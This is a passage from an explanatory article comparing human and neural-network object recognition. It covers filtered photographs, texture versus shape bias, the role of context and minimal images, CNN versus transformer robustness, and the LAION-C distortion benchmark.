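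The team then tried several ways to recover the lost accuracy. Some used a small training set, made by taking a tenth of ImageNet's training pictures and applying a random filter to each.

| ResNet-50 | Accuracy on filtered pictures | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.21% | 0% |
| Correction module, small set | 71.41% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned, small set | 72.53% | 60% |
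| Fine-tuned, all filtered pictures | 74.52% | 82% |
| Fine-tuned separately for each filter | 75.62% | 94% |

The last row is the best evidence for this view. Retraining recovered nearly all the lost accuracy with the same network design and the same filtered pictures, so the filters can't have removed much of the information needed to name the objects, at least on average. Using the 20 separate versions requires knowing which filter was applied, but a single network fine-tuned on all the filters did almost as well.

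The correction module was the team's own method, and it tries to undo a filter's effect inside the network. It rests on a standard operation called instance normalisation, which changes each value *x* in a feature map to

*γ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*,

where *μ* is the map's average, *σ* is its standard deviation, and *γ* and *β* set the new scale and level. Applied directly to the faded row of pixels, this would undo the filter completely. Fading halves both the standard deviation and each pixel's distance from the average, so (*x* − *μ*)/*σ* stays the same. Real filters are more complicated, and the module works on feature maps instead of pixels, so it can't rely on such an exact cancellation. It uses a second network to examine the picture and predict suitable values of *γ* and *β*, then adds the normalised maps to the original ones. All of ResNet-50's own weights stay fixed.

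Plain fine-tuning beat the module even on the small set, but the module did better on classes that had no filtered examples in training. When Wu and colleagues trained on filtered pictures from half the classes and tested on the other half, the module raised accuracy from 67.64% to 71.40%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 59.96%. That drop may have little to do with filters, since a network trained further without examples of 500 classes is likely to stop predicting them.

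Another approach is to remove the filter before classifying the picture. The team tried this with a style-transfer program, and accuracy dropped to 35.45%, probably because the program added flaws of its own. *CAIR* (2022) describes a small network built specifically to remove Instagram filters.

These results also give a rough estimate of how much filters mattered in 2014. Filters raised ResNet-50's top-5 error from 7.07% to 12.38%, a factor of 1.75. If they had the same effect on GoogLeNet, it would have missed about 12% of filtered photographs, and its 13 errors on such photographs would imply that about 109 of the 1,500 test photographs had filters. GoogLeNet would have missed about seven of those 109 without the filters, so filters would have caused only about six of the 13 errors. This is a guess, because the filters on ImageNet's photographs may be stronger or weaker than Instagram's.

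Wu and colleagues measured how much filters lower a network's performance, but they did not test people on the filtered pictures, so their study does not show how far the network falls behind people. A black-and-white filter might also make some of the 1,000 classes harder for people to tell apart.

Very faint or dark pictures could add to the networks' difficulty. In *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 45 image encoders with faint patterns, including striped patches on a plain background, and measured how much each encoder's output changed when the pattern was present. The encoders were generally less sensitive than people to low contrast, and their sensitivity fell faster as the picture got darker. The fall may partly reflect how image files store brightness. The tests also used patterns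 that people can barely see, while most objects in filtered photographs are much clearer.

### Whether networks really prefer texture

Burgert and colleagues argue that the test with elephant skin on a cat exaggerated networks' preference for texture. They make three criticisms of the pictures and the procedure:

- The "texture" often contained colour and pieces of shape. A texture made from many clocks, for example, still has recognisable clock parts in it.
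- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so there was more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The 2018 researchers had partly anticipated the second criticism. In a control experiment, they filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white. Networks still preferred texture, but less strongly.

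Burgert and colleagues used a simpler procedure than cue conflict. They weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They showed 20 people 800 photographs from 16 categories and had them choose from lists of names instead of icons. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture by smoothing surfaces with a method that mostly preserves edges. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each observer kept.

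| Observer | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |

The basic ResNet-50 did by far the worst when the pieces were small, about 37 pixels wide. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape, meaning the parts of an object, and that CNNs have no built-in preference for texture.

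The two middle columns don't compare shape and texture fairly, though. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces, which could cause network errors unrelated to the loss of shape. Comparing people with networks within one column is safer. With smoothing, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 21%. With colour removed, people lost almost none and the network lost about 8%, a wider gap than Geirhos and colleagues found with greyscale pictures. So even in the study that rejects texture bias, networks depended more than people on the cues that photo filters change.

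Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. Under the 2018 study's definition, a crowd of bottles can count as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. A network that recognises bottle necks could be relying on texture by that definition and on local shape by the later one. The difference matters for photo filters because fading an image is more likely to erase fine fur than a bottle neck.

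The role of training is less disputed. Modern training raised ResNet-50's score in every column of the table without changing its design, although some modern methods alter training pictures in ways that resemble the shuffling test. Burgert and colleagues also cite *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), in which Hermann, Chen and Kornblith traced texture bias mainly to the training objective and how researchers alter the training pictures. Design still seems to matter somewhat, since two other CNNs, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy under the finer shuffle.

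Networks also learn different cues from different kinds of pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on medical images and on satellite and aerial images. The medical networks generally depended more on colour, and those trained on views from above depended more on texture, which is often the best clue to whether a patch of land is a field or a housing estate.

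## The view that people succeed by using context and looking again

The fourth explanation is that people look at photographs differently from GoogLeNet. It builds on the contest organisers' suggestion that people recognise small objects from context, as when someone identifies a quill from a few faint feathers near a hand. People can also look at the feathers again, whereas GoogLeNet runs its layers once on each crop, at the same resolution everywhere, and then outputs its scores.

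An invented example shows how much the surroundings can add. Suppose a faint streak is four times as likely to appear where there is a quill as where there isn't. If one spot in 100 has a quill, seeing the streak raises the odds of a quill from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%. Next to a hand and above a sheet of parchment, perhaps one spot in five has a quill, and the same streak raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. On a beach, where one spot in 1,000 might have a quill, the streak raises the probability to only about 0.4%, so a person would probably overlook a real quill.

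If this view is right, people should do much worse on small objects when the surroundings are missing or misleading, or when they have too little time to look again. The view explains less about why people succeed on filtered photographs.

### What the eye takes in

People see sharply only near the point they are looking at. Light from that point falls on the fovea, a small region of the retina. Cones, the light-sensitive cells used in daylight, are most densely packed there (Rucci et al., 2025). To see something else sharply, people point the fovea at it with a quick eye movement called a saccade.

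Vision scientists measure the size of a picture by the angle it takes up at the eye. From 57 centimetres away, one centimetre on a screen covers about one degree. Cai and colleagues assumed 60 pixels per degree, which is typical of modern monitors. At that resolution, a 224-pixel square is 3.7 degrees wide, roughly the extent of foveal vision.

At that setting, the 2,000-pixel photograph of an ant on a flower stem is 33 degrees wide, and the ant is one degree long. A person who looks straight at the ant sees about 224 by 224 pixels around it in full detail and has a coarse view of the rest. GoogLeNet gets the same number of pixels to cover most of the photograph, so the ant is only 10 pixels long. Looking at something is therefore much like cropping and enlarging it, so this part of the view overlaps with the explanation based on lost pixels.

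The eyes also drift slightly between saccades, and according to Rucci et al., vision tends to fade when an image stays completely still on the retina. Nghiem, Witten and colleagues (2025) investigated when this drift helps and when it harms in *Fixational eye movements as active sensation for high visual acuity*, and they report that the evidence suggests it helps people see detail. Boi, Poletti and colleagues found that the alternation of saccades and drift leads people to process large-scale structure before fine detail. A person may therefore register a hand and a desk before the feathers.

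The brain also has feedback, in which later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. GoogLeNet has no such feedback when it classifies a picture. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) lists feedback as one possible reason why people need extra time to recognise objects in odd positions. Other possibilities are that evidence takes time to reach the brain, or that people have to look at several parts of the object.

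### Tiny objects with and without their surroundings

*Putting visual object recognition in context* (Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman, 2019) measured how much an object's surroundings help people recognize it. The study showed people on Mechanical Turk 2,259 photographs from COCO, covering 55 kinds of object, at 1,280 by 1,024 pixels. Each of its ten experiments had 80 participants. In most of the experiments, a box marked the object's position for one second, the photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant typed one word. Participants had almost no time for a second look, but they knew in advance where the object would be.

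The smallest objects were 16 to 32 pixels across, which the 256-pixel recipe would shrink to between 4 and 8, and the largest were 224 to 288. When people saw only the object, they named 14% of the smallest and 67% of the largest. When they saw the whole photograph, their accuracy was 4.7 times as high for the smallest objects and 1.1 times as high for the largest. That works out to about 66% and 74%, so the surroundings nearly made up for the difference in size.

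People's improvement when they saw the surrounding scene is the best evidence for the 2014 explanation. When the smallest objects were shown alone, people failed to name six out of seven of them, although they were looking in the right place and had up to four times as many pixels across as GoogLeNet would have had. Some of the improvement may be guesswork, since a person who sees a desk, a keyboard and a box beside it can answer "mouse" without seeing the mouse. Showing people the scene with the object blanked out would measure how much of it is.

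Zhang and colleagues also built a neural network, CATNet, that receives both the whole photograph and an enlarged copy of the object. Its accuracy with the surroundings was 2.5 times its accuracy without them for the smallest objects, and 1.05 times for the largest. The researchers then altered the surroundings but left the object intact.

| Surroundings | Effect on people | Effect on CATNet |
|---|---|---|
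| Slightly blurred | No measurable loss | Little loss |
| Cut into 2 by 2 pieces and shuffled | No measurable loss | No measurable loss |
| Cut into 4 by 4 pieces and shuffled | Less accurate | No measurable loss |
| Cut into 8 by 8 pieces and shuffled | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| Replaced by a similar texture | Slightly worse than the object alone | Small gain, for the smallest objects only |
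| Replaced by an unsuitable scene | Worse than the object alone | Worse than the object alone |

Blurring the surroundings did not reduce people's accuracy until the blur's standard deviation exceeded 8 pixels, which is enough to smear details about 20 pixels wide. Shrinking the photograph to a height of 256 pixels for GoogLeNet merges only 4 pixels into one along each side, so its input should keep enough of the surroundings to be useful. But for objects of the two middle sizes, blurring the object itself hurt people's accuracy more than blurring everything around it, even though blurring the object changed far fewer pixels.

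In the experiment on object size, people averaged 58% accuracy over all conditions. CATNet scored 48%, DeepLab (a segmentation network) 52% and YOLO3 (a detector) 26%. All three did worse than people on small objects in every experiment. The comparison favours the networks, because they chose from only 55 names while people could type anything.

Networks use context too, even if they weren't designed to. In the 2014 contest, programs classified extra-large things such as mosques and boathouses (96.4%) about as well as large things such as lions and schooners (97.0%). They were much worse at drawing a box around the extra-large things (73.4%) than around the large ones (82.4%). The organisers concluded that distinctive backgrounds had helped the programs name objects they couldn't locate accurately. People and networks therefore seem to differ in how well they use context when the object is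 tiny.

### Giant toothbrushes and flying pigs

Relying on context also causes errors. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) tested people on objects in unnatural conditions, such as floating in the air, appearing among unsuitable objects or having the wrong size. Each change made people less accurate. Small floating objects were slightly harder to recognise than the same objects with no surroundings. Enlarging an object made it harder to recognise despite the extra detail, because its size was wrong for the scene. The paper's own model, CRTNet, had the same general pattern but was less accurate than people, especially on small objects.

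People can even miss a giant object while looking straight at it. Eckstein, Koehler and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Humans, but Not Deep Neural Networks, Often Miss Giant Targets in Scenes* by asking 60 people to search 42 computer-generated scenes for a named object, such as a toothbrush in a bathroom. Participants had one second per scene and could move their eyes freely. Half the scenes contained the object, and in a third of those it was three to four times its proper size.

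People missed the giant objects more often than the normal ones, by 13 percentage points. Eye tracking showed that even when their gaze had landed on the object, they missed 24% of the giant ones and 12% of the normal ones, so looking in the wrong place doesn't explain the difference. When Eckstein and colleagues enlarged the whole scene by the same amount, so that the toothbrush was just as big but in proportion to its surroundings, people found it almost every time. The effect shrank towards the end of the experiment, as they got used to the strange sizes.

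Three neural detectors, tested on 12 of these scenes and 31 others, had no such difficulty. But one of them, Faster R-CNN, labelled a computer keyboard near someone's hand a "cell phone" with a probability of 0.5, although the keyboard was five times larger than the hand. Another 60 people looked at this and similar photographs and rarely made the same mistake. Eckstein and colleagues had picked the photographs because the network failed on them, so the comparison doesn't show how often such errors occur in general.

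They regard the missed toothbrushes as a side effect of a useful strategy of quickly dismissing objects that are the wrong size for the target. The same strategy should help people recognize an ant. A viewer who compares a dark speck on a stem with the flower can see that it is about the right size for an ant and far too small for a beetle-shaped brooch. A network that ignores relative size has to distinguish between the two using the speck's few pixels.

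### Minimal images

People can also recognise an object from a small piece of it. For *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision* (2016), Ullman, Assif and colleagues searched for the smallest such pieces. They started with ten greyscale pictures and made five slightly poorer versions of each by cropping it or lowering its resolution. When at least half the viewers could still name the object in a version, the researchers made five poorer versions from it, and so on. A piece counted as minimal when people could recognise it but none of the five poorer versions made from it. About 14,000 people on Mechanical Turk viewed 3,553 pieces. Each person saw only one piece from each picture, so nobody could use what they had learned from a clearer version.

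The minimal pieces were about 15 samples (roughly pixels) wide on average. A barely noticeable further loss often made them unrecognisable. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* reports that recognition fell by 71 percentage points on average for people and by 14 points for computer models on the same pieces. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features and processes that the models lacked, and suggested that feedback was probably involved.

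*Five points to check* disputes part of this conclusion, because Ullman and colleagues had selected the pieces for people. It repeats the search with BagNet-33, the BagNet that uses squares 33 pixels wide, and selects pieces based on the network's answers. At the last step, the probability the network gave to the right answer dropped by 0.99 on average. Networks therefore also have minimal images with a sharp limit, but different ones from people. The size of this drop can't be compared directly with the human result, because it measures a single network's confidence rather than the share of people who answered correctly. The finding also doesn't explain why people did better than the 2016 models on the pieces selected for people.

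Minimal images are the best evidence that people benefit from looking longer. In *What Takes the Brain so Long*, Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020) showed students ten minimal images for different lengths of time. For times from 200 to 2,000 milliseconds, some students saw a scrambled pattern straight after each minimal image, meant to interrupt further processing, and others did not. The table gives results for the minimal images, slightly larger pieces and the complete objects, all with the pattern except in the last row, where time was unlimited. Without the pattern, students already recognised 45% of the minimal images at 200 milliseconds.

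| Time on screen | Minimal image | Slightly larger piece | Whole object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0% | | 73% |
| 100 ms | 3% | | |
| 200 ms | 18% | 34% | 99% |
| 500 ms | 45% | | |
| 1,000 ms | 50% | | |
| 2,000 ms | 60% | | |
| Unlimited | 69% | 93% | 100% |

Recognition of a piece of a fly rose from 0% at 200 milliseconds with the pattern to 80% with unlimited time. People needed hardly any time to recognize whole objects, so the delay comes from seeing so little of the object. Karpathy averaged about a minute per photograph, which would have been ample time to recognize a barely visible ant.

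The cause of the delay is less certain. Benoni and colleagues doubt that eye movements cause it, because the pictures were only three degrees wide and the students were told to look at a central mark. They suggest that the brain repeatedly compares the picture with remembered objects and tries to identify the parts, such as a tie and a shirt in a picture of part of a suit.

*Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations* (Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar, 2021) gives reason to think that eye movements help people recognise minimal images. People who could look around each image for three seconds recognised 80% of them. In a pilot test, five people who kept their eyes on a central cross recognised only 32%. Another five recognised 30% when equipment moved each image with their eyes to keep it still on the retina.

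These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, since Benoni's students reached 60% in two seconds under a similar instruction to keep their eyes still. The students may have looked around anyway, and the experiment did not use eye tracking to check. Groups of five are also very small. Preventing eye movements might hurt recognition because the image fades or because keeping still takes effort, even if people don't need to inspect several places to recognize the object.

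### Whether recognition needs a second look

Repeated looking can't explain why networks fail on filtered photographs. People beat GoogLeNet on blurred and noisy pictures shown for only 200 milliseconds, and retraining a network without adding feedback recovered most of the accuracy lost to Instagram filters. More time also adds little to ordinary recognition. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports that people who saw a picture for 100 milliseconds did 92% as well as those who saw it for two seconds.

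Using context doesn't seem to require a second look either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, people did about as well with 50 milliseconds as with 200. The surroundings helped even when they appeared for just 25 milliseconds and vanished before the object appeared.

But feedback can continue after a picture disappears, so a short exposure doesn't rule it out. Zhang and colleagues tested this by showing a patterned image immediately after the picture. When the picture had been shown for 50 or 100 milliseconds, the pattern reduced how much people benefited from the surroundings, but didn't change their accuracy on the object alone. After a 200-millisecond exposure, the pattern no longer mattered. This suggests that people need extra processing to combine an object with its surroundings, and that they finish most of it within 200 milliseconds.

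CATNet imitates this process. It has one stream for the fovea, with the object enlarged to 400 by 400 pixels, and another for the whole photograph at the same size. A CNN converts both into feature maps. The network then scores every position in a map for relevance and turns the scores into weights, where position *i* with score *e*ᵢ gets

exp(*e*ᵢ) / (the sum of exp(*e*) over all positions).

If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first contributes most to the next step. A memory module combines the weighted features with what it kept from the previous step, produces an answer, and influences the next set of scores. The network can therefore give the most weight to the object in one step and to the desk in the next. It repeats this process for up to eight steps, each representing 25 milliseconds.

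Zhang and colleagues added CATNet's parts one at a time to an ordinary CNN. The CNN alone did little better than chance, because its input didn't show which object to name. Marking the object's position helped, and weighting positions produced a large gain. The separate streams and the memory module improved accuracy further. Giving the finished network more steps, to match a longer exposure, did not change its accuracy. Its advantage therefore came mostly from selecting and combining the right information.

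Feedback isn't strictly necessary for this kind of computation. *Five points to check* notes that any network with a loop that runs a fixed number of times is equivalent to a longer network without one. CATNet's eight steps could be eight successive copies of the same layers. The paper also revisits a task in which networks judge whether two shapes are the same. Earlier researchers had found that small networks of up to six layers struggled with it even after training on a million images, which seemed to show that feedback was needed. An ordinary ResNet-50 did well with 28,000 images. A loop may still be more efficient or easier to learn.

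### Telling context apart from lost pixels

This view and the one about lost pixels both predict that small objects will be hard for networks, but their predictions differ on several other tests.

| Test | If lost pixels are the cause | If context is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| People see a small object alone, in full detail | They usually name it | They often fail |
| The object appears in an unlikely setting | People do as well as before | People do worse |
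| People see the same shrunken crop as the network | They fail too | They often succeed |
| A network gets the object enlarged from the original | Most errors disappear | Many errors remain |

The first two results favour context, since people were 14% accurate on the smallest objects shown alone and did worse when the scene was unsuitable. These results show that people depend on the surroundings, but they do not show that GoogLeNet failed because it used the surroundings badly.

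Minimal images give a hint about the third test. The average minimal image is about 15 samples wide, or roughly 225 samples in all, while the ant's body has about 35 pixels in GoogLeNet's crop. People could probably not identify the ant from those pixels alone, so if they succeeded with the whole crop, much of their success would be due to the flower and stem. The comparison is loose because most minimal images show part of an object in greyscale, while the ant would be complete and in colour.

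CATNet comes close to the fourth test, and it still trailed people on small objects. But Zhang and colleagues describe its close-up as an enlarged region of the 400-pixel picture. If they enlarged it after shrinking the photograph, the close-up added no detail, and the lost-pixels view would predict the same result.

The two explanations are compatible. Resizing can remove most of an object's detail while leaving its surroundings clear, and a person may then infer from those surroundings what the object is when GoogLeNet does not. Some vision-language models zoom in before answering, which is the nearest current equivalent to a second look. Testing them doesn't by itself separate the two causes, because each zoom can give the model new pixels as well as another chance to process the picture. A fair control would give the model a second look at the same pixels.

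## Whether newer models have closed the gap on filtered images

By 2021 the best image classifiers were more accurate than people on most of the distortions researchers had tested, including the ones most like photo filters. Researchers disagree about why. The gains could come from a new architecture, the vision transformer, or from much larger training sets. It is also unclear whether the test's distortions are new to a model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures, because it may have seen them many times already.

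### People and 52 models on the same pictures

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted pictures. Twelve of the sets used distortions from the 2018 laboratory study, such as greyscale, low contrast, false colours, blur and noise. The other five contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs restyled as paintings, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

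The procedure followed the 2018 study's, and people again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. This time, people and models received pictures of the same size, 224 by 224 pixels, so neither had more detail. Several people also saw the same pictures, which let the team compare errors image by image. The team collected 85,120 human answers in all.

The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including greyscale, low contrast and false colours, the three closest to photo filters. People were still more accurate on blurred pictures, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. Averaged over all 17 sets, a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate than people, and Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million, was much more accurate than people.

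People might have done better with more time. In the experiments on minimal images, they recognised far more after two seconds than after 200 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues showed each image only briefly, to make the comparison fair to networks that run their layers only once. Their comparison therefore shows that models beat people who see an image only briefly, and a patient observer like Karpathy could still do better than the models on the hardest pictures.

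The size of the training set had the largest effect on accuracy. Standard CNNs trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. But transformers trained only on ImageNet also beat standard CNNs trained on it, so the architecture seemed to help too. Other groups had already published most of the 52 models, which differed in size and training method as well as in architecture and data, so separating these causes would require training networks for that purpose.

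### Transformers and CNNs with the same training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, with DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million. Both were trained only on ImageNet. After 100 passes through the training pictures, they were almost equally accurate on clear photographs, but the transformer made far fewer errors on ImageNet-C.

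ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S are normally trained with different recipes. The DeiT-S recipe includes three ways of altering the training pictures, such as blending two photographs or pasting part of one over another. Bai and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-50 with the whole DeiT-S recipe, then searched for the combination of the two recipes that suited ResNet-50 best.

| Network and recipe | Passes | Accuracy on clear pictures | Error on ImageNet-C |
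|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 100 | 76.9% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50, transformer's recipe | 100 | 76.3% | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50, best combination | 100 | 75.7% | 52.3 |
| DeiT-S | 100 | 76.8% | 48.0 |
| ResNet-50, transformer's recipe | 300 | 78.1% | 50.3 |
| ResNet-101, transformer's recipe | 300 | 80.2% | 45.8 |
| DeiT-S | 300 | 79.9% | 42.8 |

The errors in the last column seem to be plain percentages, since they are far below ResNet-50's usual score relative to AlexNet.

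Bai and colleagues concluded that the transformer's robustness came mainly from its architecture, particularly self-attention. When they trained a ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's answers, its error on ImageNet-C was still 54.2. When they trained DeiT-S to imitate a ResNet-50, its error was 49.3, far lower than the ResNet-50's own. DeiT-S also beat ResNet-101, which has about twice as many weights and was slightly more accurate on clear pictures.

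By their numbers, training could explain more of the gap than this conclusion suggests. At 100 passes, the best recipe removed 5.6 of the 9.9 points between the two networks. Training ResNet-50 for three times as many passes with the transformer's full recipe lowered its error to 50.3, close to the transformer's error after 100 passes.

A follow-up took the opposite side, although two of its researchers, Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, had worked on the first paper. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, trained every network with the transformer's 300-pass recipe and borrowed parts of the transformer's layout for the CNN, but not self-attention. They made three changes:

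- The first layer cuts the picture into separate square patches, as a vision transformer does, instead of sliding a small kernel over it.
- Later kernels are much larger, up to 11 by 11 cells instead of 3 by 3.
- Each block has fewer of the steps that set negative numbers to zero or rescale the maps.

| Test | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | CNN with all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (error, lower is better) | 51.2 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
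| Stylized-ImageNet (accuracy) | 9.9% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
| ImageNet-R (accuracy) | 39.2% | 41.9% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (accuracy) | 27.7% | 29.1% | 33.0% |

A CNN can therefore match this transformer without using self-attention. The result is weaker evidence that CNNs are better, because Wang and colleagues tried many CNN variants and compared them on these test collections, while the transformer's design stayed fixed. The CNN's lead on ImageNet-C is also only half a point.

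In one version of the CNN, 16-pixel patches cut the error on ImageNet-C from 47.7 to 42.5 but lowered accuracy on clear pictures from 80.0% to 77.9%. This trade-off may matter for small and thin objects, because the patch layer shrinks the picture sixteenfold in each direction in a single step. The team did not measure whether the lost accuracy came from pictures with fine detail.

*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) criticises the first of these comparisons on different grounds. It argues that Bai and colleagues' shortened training recipe made DeiT-S perform well below its best, so the result is of limited use to someone choosing a model. It compares a wider range of CNNs and transformers, each trained with its own standard recipe. That is a better way to choose a model, but it can't show whether differences in performance come from the recipe or the architecture.

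### What made CLIP different

CLIP, which learned from 400 million images, came close to people on every measure in the 2021 comparison. Its training set and training objective are unusual, and the version tested used a transformer as its image encoder. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out which of these mattered.

Researchers tested whether CLIP had better labels than ImageNet's, about 6% of which are wrong according to a study they cite. They had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet's training pictures and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its encoder did very badly on distorted pictures, so the training objective wasn't enough by itself either. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was very accurate, but its errors were less like people's than CLIP's were. The researchers concluded that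 the architecture and the objective had to work together.

None of these tests changed the pictures CLIP learned from. A better experiment would train a CNN and a transformer of the same size on 1 million, 14 million and 400 million pictures from one collection, with the training recipe tuned separately for each. If data explains most of the gains, both networks should improve by similar amounts as the training set grows. If the architecture matters more, the gap between them should remain at every training set size.

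### Why ImageNet-C no longer tests the newest models

ImageNet-C's blur and noise were out-of-distribution for networks trained only on ImageNet, meaning unlike the pictures they had learned from. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that these distortions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web. They searched LAION-400M, a public collection of this kind, for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found similar pictures.

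The same problem applies to photo filters. People often post filtered photographs online, so web-scale models have presumably seen many of them. Geirhos and colleagues also thought that CLIP had probably seen greyscale and low-contrast pictures in training. Training on common filters is good enough for a program that only needs to recognise ordinary phone photographs, but success on those filters may not predict how a model will handle a new one. The 2018 networks trained on one kind of noise failed on another that looks much the same to people.

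Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that should be very rare on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces small tiles of the picture with other pictures of a similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts random areas sideways and moves the colour channels out of line.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture in short, bent vertical strokes that keep the local colour.
- **Luminance checkerboard** lays a 14 by 14 grid over the picture and alternately brightens and darkens its cells.
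- **Geometric shapes** covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

Each filter has five strengths, from one that is nearly harmless to one that makes recognition almost impossible. The researchers applied all 30 combinations of filter and strength to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", which gave 131,040 pictures. They tested 58 vision models, and also ran GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two vision-language models from 2024, on 48,000 of the pictures.

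Nineteen students took the same test in a laboratory and gave 11,400 answers. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in 2021, and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They earned a bonus for high scores. They practised beforehand on other distortions, so they couldn't learn the six used in the test.

### Where models beat people and where they don't

The table gives accuracy averaged over the five filter strengths. Chance accuracy is about 6%. EVA-02 is a large vision transformer, ConvNeXt is a large CNN trained on LAION with CLIP's method, and the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

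| Distortion | Best person | Average person | EVA-02 | ConvNeXt | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 50.8% | 53.6% | 53.0% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 71.8% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 53.4% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4% | 53.1% | 93.6% | 77.4% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 34.3% | 76.4% | 52.2% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
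| Stickers | 35.7% | 29.1% | 40.6% | 20.8% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
| All six | 55.2% | 47.0% | 66.8% | 54.8% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

EVA-02 beat the average person on all six distortions. The best person matched or slightly beat it on mosaics and glitched pictures, though, and people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best-person scores come from different people, since each student saw only two of the distortions, and each is the top score among about six students.

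ResNet-50 was far behind people on every distortion, and on stickers it was barely better than guessing. This was a modern version with a better training recipe, which scored 81.2% on clear ImageNet pictures but was still not robust to unfamiliar distortions. The large ConvNeXt, another CNN, beat the average person on five of the six distortions, which shows that a CNN can reach human accuracy on these pictures. ConvNeXt is also much bigger than ResNet-50 and has a newer design, so its advantage can't be attributed to web-scale training alone.

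The luminance checkerboard is the closest of the six to a photo filter, because it changes brightness and leaves the object in place. Models also had one of their largest leads over people on it. Li and colleagues suggest that transformers do well because they process patches separately and can process light and dark areas independently. But ConvNeXt, which has no self-attention, also beat the best person by 14 points.

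Models had another large lead on geometric shapes, but this may not come from recognising the objects. At the strongest level, the shapes cover about 93% of the object, and the stickers about 92%. Li and colleagues think some models use the visible background. A patch of water makes "boat" or "fish" more likely even if the object is hidden. Repeating the test with the same objects on a plain background would show how much of the lead depends on the background.

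### Exposure or generalisation

LAION-C tests generalisation only if its distortions are unfamiliar to the models. To show that they are, Li and colleagues use a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, based on features from a CLIP encoder. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also point out that models do much worse on LAION-C. That is weaker evidence, because an object with nine tenths of it covered would be hard to recognise even for a model trained on many such pictures.

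Another experiment shows how much difference exposure to the distortions can make. Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet pictures altered with the six distortions.

| Distortion | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
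| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

For the strongest vertical lines, the model's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the pictures still contained enough information to identify most of the objects, but the model had initially failed to use it. The model also improved on geometric shapes and stickers, though the paper gives two conflicting sets of scores for these.

Newer models' gains seem to come from both exposure to the distortions and generalisation. Training on a distortion can add 40 points, so a web-scale model's high score on ImageNet-C is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. But training on the same distortions probably can't explain why EVA-02 beat the average person on six that were invented for the test. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, about one pair in six changed order between the two benchmarks (rank correlation 0.66).

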